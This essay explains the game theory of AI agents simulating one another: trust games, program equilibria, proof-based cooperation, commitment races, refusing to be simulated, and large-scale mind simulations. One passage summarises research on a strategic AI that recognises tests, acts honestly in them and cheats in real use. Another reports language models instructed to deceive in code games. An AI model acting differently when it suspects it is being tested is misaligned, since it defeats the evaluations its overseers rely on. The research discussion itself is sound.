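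Another class combines trust with coordination. Suppose the buyer and seller must first pick the same marketplace, or the deal fails, and the seller can then cheat. If they prefer different marketplaces, the seller can go mostly to the buyer's favourite and sometimes to its own. By simulating the seller, the buyer learns where to go, which is still valuable even if the buyer can't learn whether the seller will cheat this time. This helps both sides only if failing to win the buyer's trust is also bad enough for the seller.

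Finally, private randomness protects secrets. In the password game, the partner can generate its password with a private coin. A copy will then reveal only that every password is equally likely, so the partners can start the project again. Kovařík and colleagues use this to prove that mixed-strategy simulation helps in some games where pure-strategy simulation doesn't, so learning less about the other player is sometimes better.

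There is probably no quick general test for whether mixed-strategy simulation helps, because the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as satisfiability). The proof combines two games. In the first, both players get 0 without simulation, while simulation always makes a good outcome possible, with payoffs of 1 − *c* and 1. The second comes from a family of games that always have an equilibrium worth 0 to each player and may also have one worth 1 to each. Simulation doesn't change either equilibrium. It therefore helps in the combined game only if the equilibrium worth 1 to each player doesn't exist, and determining whether it exists is NP-hard.

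So the hard part is working out what the players could have achieved without simulation. This result applies to the worst cases among games with many actions, and small games like the ones above are still easy to solve.

### Faulty copies and shared results

Real copies are less reliable than those in the models. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) showed that even slight errors in observing a first mover's choice can remove the advantage of moving first, at least if neither player randomises. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment in which experienced human players didn't behave as this result predicts.

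In the trust game, trade can continue despite moderate simulation errors. If a simulation misses one cheat in ten but never flags an honest seller as a cheat, the buyer has to simulate about 56% of the time instead of 50%, and about 89% of sellers are honest instead of 90%. If the simulation misses more than half of all cheats, sellers do better by cheating even if the buyer simulates every time, and trade stops.

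In the extreme case, the copy can recognise a simulation, so it can act honestly there and cheat in the real deal. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simple model that such tests reveal nothing about a strategic AI that cares only about real use. If the AI can't tell a test from real use, testing catches some misbehaviour and discourages the rest.

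The models also have only one simulator. If two sides can each run the other, we also have to work out what a copy does when it starts running copies itself. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) is one recent attempt to formalize such games. A seller with many customers is a simpler case. Suppose a hundred buyers deal with the same program, and any buyer that simulates it and finds that it cheats immediately warns the others. To make cheating unprofitable, the chance that at least one buyer simulates has to be one half. Each buyer then needs to simulate only about 0.7% of the time, so a hundred deals require about 0.7 simulations instead of 50. But buyers now rely partly on one another's checks, so only about 80% of sellers are honest when a simulation costs 0.1. If agents share what they learn, far fewer simulations can support nearly as much trust.

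In both models, the cost of simulation is fixed and outside the players' control. Kovařík and colleagues note that a hostile agent could make itself harder to analyse, while an agent that wanted to be trusted could subsidise those simulating it. They doubt that a subsidy could make simulation completely free, because the simulating player would be tempted to do a careless job and keep the money.

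### When runs get cheaper and agents get larger

After an intelligence explosion, computing might cost a thousandth of what it does now, while agents might use a thousand times as much of it for each decision. A simulation would then cost as much as before. The outcome of the trust game depends on this cost relative to the value of the deal. One reason to expect the ratio to stay low is that a rational seller won't spend more on a decision than the decision is worth to it. If the seller spends 1% of the deal's value on deciding whether to be honest, running an exact copy of that decision costs the buyer about 1% as well, and 99% of sellers would be honest.

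This estimate leaves out the cost of simulating the seller's surroundings. It also fails if the seller makes one expensive decision that affects a million small customers, none of whom has enough at stake to pay for a copy. They could share the cost, but each would prefer to let somebody else pay.

Kovařík and colleagues point out that their results also apply to paying to predict an agent in ways other than running a copy, such as reading its code. If a proof of the seller's honesty cost less than an episode, buyers could check proofs half the time instead of running copies.

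A behavioural model is a poorer substitute if it only summarises the seller's record. In equilibrium, the buyer already knows that nine sellers in ten are honest, so learning this again from a model is worth nothing. The buyer pays to learn whether this seller will cheat in this deal. A behavioural model could still replace copies if it could distinguish cheats from honest sellers, and by the calculation for faulty copies, it would only have to catch somewhat more than half of the cheats. That would be difficult if the seller had just submitted a new program with no record.

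## What happens when both sides simulate, or one refuses to be simulated?

If the buyer and the seller have each other's code, each can try to predict the other by running that code. The buyer's copy of the seller then runs a copy of the buyer, which runs another copy of the seller, and so on forever. More computing power doesn't help, because a program that runs another program to the end takes more steps than the program it runs, so each would have to take more steps than the other.

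### An agent that does the opposite

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. He imagined a predictor and a person whose strongest wish is to avoid being predicted. If the predictor can work out what the person will do, a person with the same information and ability can repeat the calculation, learn the prediction and do something else. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both have time to finish. The longer either one calculates, the more time the other needs. Whatever time one has, the other could be given enough to finish, but they can't both have enough at once.

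When both programs have deadlines, the one with more computing power can win. Suppose the seller spends up to ten minutes running a copy of the buyer to find out what the buyer predicts it will do. If it finds the prediction, it does the opposite, and if it runs out of time, it delivers. A buyer with a much faster computer can run the seller's whole program, a calculation the seller would need more than ten minutes to repeat. The buyer's copy of the seller runs out of time and delivers, and so does the real seller. A buyer that used a quick behavioural model would do worse unless it kept the model secret, because the seller could repeat that calculation in seconds.

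Agents have a reason to defy predictions in games like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. When they want to cooperate, they often want the other side to predict them correctly, and the main obstacle is then the regress of each side simulating the other.

### Cooperating before looking

Suppose the buyer and the seller can each either take $1 or give the other $3. Each agent is $1 better off taking the dollar, whatever the other does. Both therefore take it and end up with $1 each, when they could have had $3 each if both had given. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which giving is cooperating and taking is defecting.

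Now suppose each owner submits a program to make the choice, and each program can read the other's code first. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium between such programs. In a cooperative one that researchers found in the 1980s, both owners submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Neither program has to run the other, but an extra space in one of them is enough to make both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to warring cliques.

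Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that doesn't depend on the exact wording of the other program's code. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with its own code as the input, and does whatever that copy did. If both owners submit this program, each copy runs another until one cooperates immediately, which each does with probability ε. The copies above it then cooperate one after another, and so do the two real programs.

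The chain contains exactly *k* copies with probability (1 − ε)^*k* · ε, so the average number of copies is (1 − ε)/ε, or just under 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, each real program runs 99 copies on average, and about one chain in twenty has more than 300.

Two such programs may need far fewer copies than that. If the seller's program cooperates with probability *q*, the buyer's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Raising *q* by one percentage point costs the seller a cent and earns it 3(1 − ε) cents, so full cooperation pays best as long as ε is below 2/3. With ε = 1/2, the chain has one copy on average. In general, if cooperating costs an agent *g* and gives the other agent *b*, ε has to be below 1 − *g*/*b*, so the average number of copies has to be above *g*/(*b* − *g*). That threshold is half a copy when *g* is $1 and *b* is $3, but 100 copies when *b* is $1.01. The reason to keep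 ε small is that Oesterheld's program cooperates a fraction ε of the time even with programs that always defect.

Most of these copies are unnecessary. In *49*, an episode of an AI safety podcast, Filan (2026) suggested to Oesterheld that the long back-and-forth was wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, and said that a clever compiler (software that turns code into a form a machine can run) could recognise the pattern. It would draw the length of the chain at random and work out the result without running any of the copies. In this game, it wouldn't even need to draw the length, because the result is always cooperation. Agents that recognised each other's programs in this way could reach the same result without running any copies.

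### Three pirates and two test runs

With three players, Oesterheld's program fails if each program simply runs both of the others, because every copy starts two more with probability 1 − ε and the copies multiply. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that when ε is below 1/2, the probability that this process ever ends is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% for ε = 0.01.

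They solve this by letting all the programs read the same list of random numbers. Each program's depth is the count of numbers before the first one below ε. At depth zero, a program acts without running any copies. Otherwise, it runs copies of all the programs but deletes numbers from the start of the list it passes to them. This puts the copies at smaller depths, so the process must end. The copies still multiply from level to level, but most are duplicates, so a program that stores its results needs to run each player only once at each depth. For three players and ε = 0.01, that is about 300 copies on average.

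With shared random numbers, programs like these can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player more than it could get if the others did their best to punish it. Without them, some cooperation becomes impossible. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get ten each if they all cooperate. A pirate who alone tries to run off with the gold gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If both of the others hire lawyers, everybody gets nine, but one lawyer isn't enough to stop the theft, so the punishment works only if both of the others notice it. When the programs draw their own random numbers, their simulations go to different depths. A pirate's program can steal only when its own depth is large, and each of the others detects the theft only when its depth is larger still. Cooper and colleagues prove that this prevents programs that learn about one another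 only by running copies from sustaining cooperation among all three pirates.

Sometimes running one extra copy is enough to restore cooperation. Suppose a buyer can keep $3 or send it to a seller, who then receives $6 and can either be fair and return $4 or be greedy and keep it all. The seller can choose at random, using a coin the buyer can't see. If the buyer runs the seller's program once and sends the money when the copy is fair, a seller that is greedy a quarter of the time gets the money in 75% of cases and earns $3 on average when it does. Its overall average is $2.25, compared with $2 for always being fair. If the buyer instead runs the program twice, with separate random numbers, and requires both copies to be fair, the same seller gets the money in only 56% of cases and averages about $1.69. No other rate of greed beats $2, so the seller gains nothing by being greedy.

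This works even though a private coin ruined trade in the one-sided trust game, because the buyer here fixes its rule in advance instead of deciding what is best after seeing the result. Copies are also free in this model. If each copy had a cost, a buyer facing a seller that was always fair would save money by submitting a program that skipped the test, and the seller could then be greedy.

### Watching the simulation together

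In a program game, the owners make all their decisions when they submit their programs. Kovarik and colleagues study agents that decide for themselves after watching a simulation of their own meeting. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single simulation doesn't lead them to cooperate. Once they have watched it, they know that they are real and that nobody will react to their choice, so they defect.

The simulated agents must therefore also watch a simulation before choosing, and so must the agents in that one. The device that runs the simulations has a fixed chance of failing each time, say 1%, which keeps the nesting from going on forever. Kovarik and colleagues call this recursive joint simulation. An agent's chance of being the real one is 1%, however many levels it has watched.

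Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent that defects gains $1 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents watching it will also defect, and its real counterpart will get $1 instead of $3. With a 1% chance of being real, the agent would lose an average of $1.97 by defecting (0.01 · 1 − 0.99 · 2), so it cooperates. This holds even if the agent cares only about the real outcome.

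Kovarik and colleagues prove that joint simulation is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly without knowing which round is the last. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real choice to the last. Joint simulation therefore allows everything that repeated play allows, including extortion. For example, one agent could demand that the other let itself be cheated whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect few such outcomes in practice, because agents would have to agree to joint simulation and would do so only if they expected to gain.

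A known limit on computing is a more serious problem. If everybody knows the device can go at most 100 levels deep, an agent that has watched 100 levels knows it is real and defects. An agent that has watched 99 expects any agents above it to defect whatever it does, so it defects too, and the same reasoning leads every agent down to the deepest simulation to defect. Agents then cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma only if they are uncertain about the limit.

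The agents must also be unable to tell whether they are real or simulated. This is easy to arrange for simple tasks. For example, suppose Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity if the other does. Each sends a program to a third person, who runs the joint simulation and donates what the top-level programs output, up to $100,000 each. The programs see only lists of earlier donations, which look the same at every level. If the agents instead paid from real bank accounts, the third person would have to build convincing copies of the banks.

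### Agreement by proof

Programs can also cooperate without running each other. For example, a program could cooperate if it can prove the statement "if this program cooperates, so does the other one", and otherwise defect. Against an exact copy, the proof is trivial, since both halves of the statement are about the same program. If the other program differs only by a few extra spaces in its code, the proof is only slightly longer.

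Barasz and colleagues study a program with a simpler rule, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates. When two FairBots meet, each proof seems to depend on the other, as in the regress. They cooperate anyway, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *P* is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, making *P* true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *P*. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. This works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different systems of logic.

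This method doesn't need more computation as ε shrinks, because there is no chain of copies. Each program only has to search for proofs up to a sufficient length, which can differ between the two. But trying every possible proof would take impossibly long to reach a proof of any substantial length, so in practice a program would need a way to narrow the search. The method also requires code that we can prove things about, which rules out most large neural networks, at least for now, whereas Oesterheld's program can handle any network it can run.

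Proof-based cooperation also depends on what the programs try to prove. If each of two programs defects when it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates, both will defect. The argument is the same, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped.

FairBot and Oesterheld's program cooperate even with a program that always cooperates, which may be a flaw, since they could defect and take the extra dollar. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, avoids this by requiring a second proof, that the other program defects against one that always defects. Oesterheld told Filan that it wasn't obvious how bad this flaw is. An owner might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and others that first check how your program treats that one, and your program can't tell whether it is in the actual game or in such a check.

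The two methods work together. If the buyer submits the program that looks for the if-then proof and the seller submits Oesterheld's, the proof is easy, because the seller's program either cooperates outright or does whatever the buyer's program does. The buyer's program then cooperates without running any copies, and the seller's runs at most one. Two of Oesterheld's programs with ε = 0.01 would have run 99 each. A few agents that can prove things could therefore save their partners many simulations.

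### Language models with readable programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could play games of this kind. The models first read 239 programs written by people for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs had no telltale names or comments, and 84% of the time when every name was a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

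Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the correct answers by running the programs, which takes almost no computation for ten rounds. Current models would probably score higher than o4-mini, but reading the code had no advantage over running it here.

The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and between stages the models could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive when it would raise their score. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, where a player loses points when the other player takes their coins.

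The deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents. The submitted programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The models still adapted to their opponents. After the first stage, a judge model classed only 9.9% of their programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. But the models increasingly relied on what had happened in earlier stages, which is closer to using a behavioural model than to running a copy. In one match, a program simulated its opponent's next move, but it used a simple guess at how a greedy player would move instead of the opponent's actual code.

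Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kind of model would spread if those with higher scores became more common. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. Readable code therefore made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it, much as the theory predicts.

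### When the better predictor loses

Sometimes an agent does better if it can't predict the other side. Suppose the buyer and the seller are bargaining over a $10 gain. Each can insist on $8 or be willing to settle. If both settle, they get $5 each. If only one insists, it gets $8 and the other gets $2. If both insist, they make no deal and get nothing. This is a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

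A buyer that always predicts the seller correctly and then does what pays best is easy to exploit. If the seller's owner submits a program that always insists, the buyer foresees this and settles for $2. If neither side could predict the other, there would be an equilibrium in which each insists 60% of the time and earns $3.20 on average. The buyer's ability to predict therefore costs it $1.20, and the seller doesn't need that ability to exploit it. The idea that an irreversible commitment can benefit whoever makes it goes back at least to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining, according to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021).

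In 2010, Gary Drescher described a related puzzle called "agent simulates predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take only the closed box. In Drescher's version, the agent can run the predictor's code in full, while the predictor has only a general understanding of how the agent reasons. The agent runs the code, learns what is in the closed box, and takes both boxes, since doing so is worth $1,000 more whether or not the closed box is empty. The predictor understands the agent well enough to expect this, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent that was unable to run the predictor and took only the closed box could have gotten $1 million.

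The agent could avoid this by deciding to take one box before running the predictor and then sticking to that decision, as long as the predictor can tell that the agent will do so. AI agents may have more ways to arrange this than people do. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents might choose not to store some information in memory because ignorance can be an advantage.

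If the first side to commit wins, everybody has a reason to commit quickly, perhaps before thinking about what the others will do. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019. If two agents both rush to insist on $8 out of $10, they will both get nothing, and with higher stakes such a clash could be a disaster. An agent in such a race might avoid running copies of its rivals so that it doesn't learn they have already committed. But a rival that has committed will want others to read its code, because its commitment can only influence those who know about it.

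One reply is that accurate prediction does no harm by itself. The buyer in the game of chicken loses because it always gives in whenever that earns it more. Suppose it instead submitted a program like Oesterheld's, which settles with a small probability ε and otherwise copies the seller's choice. A seller that always insisted would then get $8 with probability ε and nothing the rest of the time. The buyer could also accept the $2 with a probability slightly below 5/8. A seller that insisted would then earn just under $5 on average, so it would do better to settle.

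These policies work only if the seller's owner learns of them before choosing a program. If the seller's program is already fixed, the buyer loses money by refusing the $2, so being first still has some advantage. The sides may also disagree about what is fair. If the seller honestly thinks it deserves $6 and the buyer thinks it deserves $5, a buyer applying the same rule would turn down slightly more than one deal in six.

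*Boomerang*, a proposed protocol for avoiding some of these races, adds a compulsory delay before a commitment becomes binding. When the delay ends, the agent can confirm or withdraw the commitment, and it can base this decision on what the other agents have decided. Two agents that had both rushed to insist could then notice the clash and back down, provided both had adopted the protocol.

### Refusing to be copied

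An agent can also stop others from simulating it by keeping its code private. It may have innocent reasons to do so, since its memory may hold passwords or other customers' data. It could share its weights without the memory, but then the copy might decide differently from the original.

A seller may also refuse to be simulated because the buyer could steal the copy. If the copy can do what the seller does, a buyer that can run it for one episode could keep running it for a year and stop paying for the service. The buyer could also practise against the copy until it found a weakness, as the program that beat KataGo did. Oesterheld told Filan that trading firms usually hide how their trading programs work, because what one trader gains another loses.

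Even a seller with no weaknesses may not want the buyer to know the lowest price it would accept. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses games in which the other side, if it knew everything about an agent, would leave it with only the minimum it would accept. In some equilibria of these games, an agent that can prove facts about itself ends up worse off than one that can't.

The main argument against refusing to be simulated is that others may take it as a bad sign. Suppose there are equal numbers of sellers that keep 100%, 80%, 60% and 40% of their contracts, and buyers pay more to sellers they expect to be more reliable. If nobody reveals anything, buyers expect the average, 70%. The 100% and 80% sellers then gain by letting buyers run copies of them. The average of those left is 50%, so the 60% sellers gain by doing the same. Only the 40% sellers still refuse, so buyers take any refusal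 as a sign of 40% reliability, a process economists call unraveling.

If some sellers refuse for innocent reasons, others may be able to keep their code private too. Suppose half the sellers of each kind can't reveal their code even if they want to, perhaps because it contains other people's secrets. The other half of the 100% and 80% sellers still reveal theirs. The remaining sellers average about 63% reliability, so a 60% seller does better by staying silent. A perfectly reliable seller that has to refuse still suffers, but much less than if buyers took it for a 40% one. The same game can also have several equilibria. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) studies a class of games in which the equilibria that are best for the receiver of the information involve full disclosure, but in other equilibria the sender keeps some cases indistinguishable.

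DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give an example in which refusing inspection can lead to war. Two countries are close to war over a territory, and one offers to divide it. The other has a strong army, which it could prove by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The first country wouldn't attack on a guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, but it would attack if it knew the weak point. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that only a weak opponent would accept, and they go to war.

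The countries could avoid this war if the strong one revealed its strength only to an opponent whose program was committed not to exploit that information. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with conditional promises of this kind, agents can reach every efficient outcome that gives each at least what it could get if the others punished it. They also show how to build such programs by extending Oesterheld's, adding a shared source of randomness so that the simulations end when there are several players.

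Sellers could also allow simulation without giving away their code. Kovarik and colleagues note that people shouldn't have to reveal a bank password to show that they aren't planning a betrayal. A third party that both sides trust could run the copy and tell the buyer only whether it delivered, and cryptography might eventually let the two sides run it jointly without a third party. The seller could also limit the number of simulated episodes. A few hundred would be enough for the buyer to learn how the seller usually responds when a rival offers double, but the limit would make it much harder to find a weakness like KataGo's.

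## Which simulations would be run after an intelligence explosion, and would the copies be persons?

Running a seller's program for a few hundred episodes, each perhaps a few minutes long, is a small simulation. People who expect advanced agents to simulate one another have often imagined much larger ones, up to rerunning the history of a planet. The proposals differ in who would pay for the simulation and how much of it has to be accurate, and some simulations would be far easier than others to replace with analysis or a behavioural model.

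### Testing a worker

Much of the writing on this subject concerns whole brain emulations, programs that would copy a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human. The economist Robin Hanson calls them ems and describes the economy they might create in his book *The Age of Em*. In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he expects most ems to be copies of the best few hundred humans and to run at about a thousand times human speed. Most would be "spurs", which last a few hours and then end or retire.

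Very few of these copies would be simulations in the sense used here. A spur that spends three hours writing a report is run to produce the report, not to predict what an agent will do. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a firm could save a worker's state at its most alert, start a fresh copy for every job that takes less than an hour, and delete the copy afterwards. Such a world would have many short-lived copies even if rhollerith was right and nobody ran one just to see what it would do.

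An employer or a government might also test the saved state before relying on it. Shulman suggests putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspecting their software directly, to determine their loyalties. A critic of Hanson, writing on the economics site Econlib (2016), describes a cruder test of ability, in which the employer makes a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death incentives to excel, and holds every other copy to the standard they reached.

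Such a test might last a working day, which takes about 29 seconds at a thousand times human speed. Loyalty would take longer to test than skill. The copy is exact, so the hard part is making its surroundings realistic, as it is when testing today's models. Where testing is routine, any sensible em (brain emulation) would wonder whether it was being tested. Hanson's *Ems in Walkaway* quotes a character in a novel who asks whether an em ever wonders if it is "in a default lab, being tricked about the world around you".

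Employers might not run many of these tests, because the results apply to every copy made from the same saved state. If 100 million workers are copies of 300 people, and employers test 50 copies of each person, that is 15,000 tests, or one for about every 6,700 workers. The results go out of date as the copies have different experiences. Shulman's solution is to use copies that agree to end after a limited time, before their values change, so the original test remains valid.

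Finding better ways to educate ems would take many more runs. Shulman imagines trying different methods on thousands or millions of copies, starting the next generation from the best performers, and deleting the rest. Firms could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs or brain surgery, though he expects most of those changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. A behavioural model would be of limited use for predicting their effects, since there would be no record of how the altered mind behaves.

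Analysis is also a weaker alternative to running copies for ems than for other software, because nobody designed the human brain to be understood. An employer choosing between an em and an AI built to be verifiable might therefore prefer the AI, and would then need few tests of either.

A thief could interrogate a copy. Another character in the novel warns that anyone with your backup could "trick you into the worst betrayals". The thief could try a different lie on each copy until one revealed the secret, and no copy would remember the earlier attempts. This would take only repeated attempts, while reading the secret directly out of an emulated brain would require knowing how that brain stores it. The obvious defence is to encrypt the backup.

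### Rehearsals and sealed boxes

An agent about to negotiate could rehearse with a copy of the other side, trying many opening offers and then using the one that went best. Each rehearsal would last as long as the negotiation. To be useful, the copy must contain what the other side knows about its own alternatives, which is the information the other side protects most carefully. Otherwise the agent has to guess it. For routine purchases, a behavioural model would probably work as well as a copy.

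Scott Alexander's half-serious April Fools' Day essay *The Hour I First Believed* imagines two players who can't communicate but have perfect simulations of each other's brains. Each negotiates with its copy of the other, finds that the other would accept the deal, and keeps to it. The essay also describes how superintelligences could avoid most negotiation. If two of them agreed on their odds in a war, say 60 to 40, they could rewrite themselves as one agent that pursues both sets of goals in that proportion. They would have to predict the war once, and other agents would then have one fewer party to simulate.

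Hanson, in *Bits Of Secrets*, proposes a use that both sides would agree to. Suppose a seller could convince a buyer that its price is fair, but only by revealing its costs. A copy of each goes into an isolated box, where the seller's copy explains everything and the buyer's copy then outputs yes or no. The box and its contents are erased. The originals learn only that answer, which tells the buyer what it would conclude if it knew the secret.

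The length of the conversation and the records that the copies consulted could reveal information, so Hanson would run every box for a standard time with hidden access to a standard set of sources. The seller's copy might also threaten the buyer's copy instead of persuading it. A judge in the box could watch for threats and return "void" if it saw one.

Cryptography can already prove some simple facts about hidden data, such as that a number is above 900, without revealing the data. Whether an argument would persuade a particular buyer isn't such a simple fact, so the box seems to need an exact copy of the buyer. But the copy doesn't have to run for every question. Hanson suggests setting up prediction markets on what the boxes would return and running only a small percentage of the boxes. If one box in fifty runs, with three minds in it for an hour, each question takes an average of 3.6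 minutes of simulated thought.

### Consulting stored minds

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have considered how advanced AI could let an institution lock in its values for a very long time. Any set of written rules will eventually have to be applied to a case that its writers never thought of. If the institution has stored the writers' minds, it can start copies of them, explain the new case, ask for a verdict and then delete the copies, so that the stored versions never change.

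The simulator here would be a government, or a dominant AI that wants to keep to its founders' wishes. An episode might last from an afternoon to several months, since somebody who has been in storage for a thousand years would need time to learn what has changed. The copies have to be accurate, but nobody has to deceive them about where they are, because a copy that knows it is a copy can still give an honest opinion. The problem of agents recognising a test therefore doesn't arise. The copies would still need a fair briefing, since whoever explains the case can influence the verdict. A careful institution might run several panels with different briefings to see whether they agree.

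A behavioural model could decide most cases once there were enough earlier verdicts to learn from, and the stored minds could hear appeals. Weak versions of such models already exist. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of AI systems that imitate people, including systems that answer surveys in their place and anticipate their future behaviour. But if the rules define the right verdict as whatever the founders would have decided, the institution has a special reason to ask copies of the founders whenever the model's prediction is uncertain.

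### Rerunning a civilisation

In *Dreams of AIXI*, Cannell expected both historical simulations, which reconstruct a past, and future simulations, which show what would happen if the simulator took some action. In his main example, the first civilisation to spread through the galaxy finds many planets with life. It simulates each planet's future to see what kind of civilisation will develop there, and then decides whether to intervene.

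An episode could cover thousands or even billions of simulated years, so nobody could simulate everything in detail. Cannell thought simulators would concentrate on whatever affects the future most per unit of computation, which meant human brains rather than the interior of the Earth or the exact weather. A butterfly may well change history by altering the weather, but tracing its effects would take far too much computation, so simulators would instead use random weather and run the whole history several times.

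He also argued that minds take less computation than their physical complexity suggests. You can reproduce what a desktop computer does from its software and data, without simulating its molecules, and he expected the same to be true of brains. He put the information in a human mind at about 10^15 bits, which comes to about 10^24 bytes for eight billion people. He thought an ideal computer the size of a laptop could simulate them all, covering millennia in seconds. He didn't show the calculation, so this is only a guess about physical limits.

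Other methods could replace much of this simulation. A forecaster can predict an election from polls without simulating any voters. If a thousand detailed runs of a history end in a thousand different ways, the result is a set of probabilities, and a rough model that yields the same probabilities is just as useful. Simulating minds in detail is worthwhile only where the detail changes those probabilities, for instance if a war depends on how three particular leaders react to a false alarm.

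The following sizes are invented, but they show how much depends on whether anyone runs a full civilisation.

| Purpose | Simulated minds | Hours of simulated thought |
|---|---|---|
| One sealed box | 3 for an hour | 3 |
| Testing one worker | 50 for 8 hours | 400 |
| A panel of stored minds | 100 for 40 hours | 4,000 |
| A century of a civilisation | 8 billion for 100 years | about 7 × 10^15 |

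One simulation of the century contains as much simulated thought as about 18 trillion tests of a worker. So if even one agent liked to simulate history in detail, a world where agents rarely simulated one another could contain more simulated minds than a world where they did so constantly.

### Where other superintelligences come from

In a 2012 talk, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, proposed another reason to simulate civilisations. A superintelligence may want to communicate with others it has never met, and it could simulate how superintelligences arise to learn what they are likely to be like. It might also run these simulations to prepare to defend itself against aliens that expand aggressively.

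Tallinn suggested that the simulator would do this with a branching tree. It runs one civilisation until that civilisation produces a superintelligence, goes back a little way, changes some details, and runs it forward again. Suppose a full history takes 1,000 units of computing and the simulator wants 1,024 different endings. Running every history from the start would take 1,024,000 units. Rerunning only the last tenth each time would take 1,000 + 1,023 · 100 = 103,300 units, about a tenth as much.

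This is quite different from running a copy, because nobody has the code of an alien superintelligence. The simulator has to invent the agents it wants to learn about, and it has no record to check them against. It is also looking for statistics, such as what share of superintelligences are aggressive, and a general theory might provide these better than any number of runs. But a theory of how superintelligences arise would also have to be tested, and simulated histories may be the only thing to test it on.

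Safety is another reason to prefer theory. According to Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks no AI should consider distant civilisations in much detail unless the AI is extremely safe and robust. A sufficiently detailed model of a hostile superintelligence would itself be a hostile superintelligence, running on the simulator's computers.

### One dominant agent or many rivals

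If a thousand agents of similar ability all wanted to predict one another, there would be 999,000 pairs of predictor and target, and every new version of an agent would create 999 more. Sharing results and behavioural models would reduce the number of runs but would not eliminate the demand for them. If a single agent dominated, most of that demand would disappear, because the agent would have nobody to bargain with, no rivals to interrogate, and no reason to fear that others were practising on a copy of it.

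Before replacing itself with an improved version, the agent would still want to predict whether that version would pursue the same goals. rhollerith's argument is most persuasive here, because the agent can choose among possible successors and reject any that it can't understand. It also has no competitor to hurry it, so it can wait for a slow proof. But a mistake would be permanent, so a careful agent would probably run tests as well.

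Distance might make even a single agent less unified. Cannell pointed out that the speed of light limits how large a mind can be without becoming slow. A part of the agent on Earth would wait about eight hours for a reply from a part near Neptune. It could instead run a copy of the distant part, as it was when they last communicated, and act on what the copy decides. Between stars the wait would be years, and after a few centuries of separate experience the parts might effectively be rivals.

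Shulman describes an arrangement between these extremes. Rival powers could enforce treaties with monitoring teams that contain copies of members from every side, sealed inside a program whose code everyone can read. The teams would look for violations, report them in short public messages, and then return to their saved states so that no power would learn another's secrets. Such a world would be nearly as orderly as one with a single ruler, but it would not necessarily involve less simulation, because the teams would "observe and test every member of the global citizenry".

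### A prediction that may be a person

Several of these uses involve minds that might matter morally. Yudkowsky raised this problem in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). An AI that wants to predict people as accurately as possible may end up with a model so detailed that it is a person. The model would say it is conscious if asked, for much the same reason that the human does, though it needn't be the same person as the human it models. The AI may consider millions or trillions of such models while looking for the right one, and delete each of them when it turns out to be wrong.

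Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should check its models with a nonperson predicate, a test that must output 1 for anything that is a person and may output either 0 or 1 for anything else. A 0 therefore guarantees that the model is not a person, while a 1 only means that it might be. The AI may run only the models that get a 0. Because uncertain cases can be treated as persons, nobody needs a complete theory of consciousness to apply this policy. A test that always outputs 1 would satisfy the definition but would be useless, since the AI needs some models of people that it can run. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no useful test to offer.

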